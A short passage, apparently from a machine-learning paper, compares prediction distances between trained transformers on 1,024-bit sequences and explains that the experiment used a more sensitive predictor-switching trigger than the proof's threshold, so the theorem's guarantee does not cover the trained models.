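| Urn transformer | 1.00 | 0.153 |

Tiny differences in each prediction accumulate over 1,024 bits, so even retraining with another seed produces a distance of 0.42. Per prediction, the robust transformer differs from the first transformer only slightly more than the retrained copy does.

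The experiment also used a much more sensitive trigger than the proof. With $\alpha=1$ and 1,024 rounds, the proof's threshold is about 0.49 halfway through, when the first predictor's regret on the reversed process would peak at about 0.33, so the proof's rule would almost never have switched away from the first predictor on that process. The more sensitive trigger worked on the eight processes tested, but the theorem's guarantee for every sequence does not cover the trained transformers.
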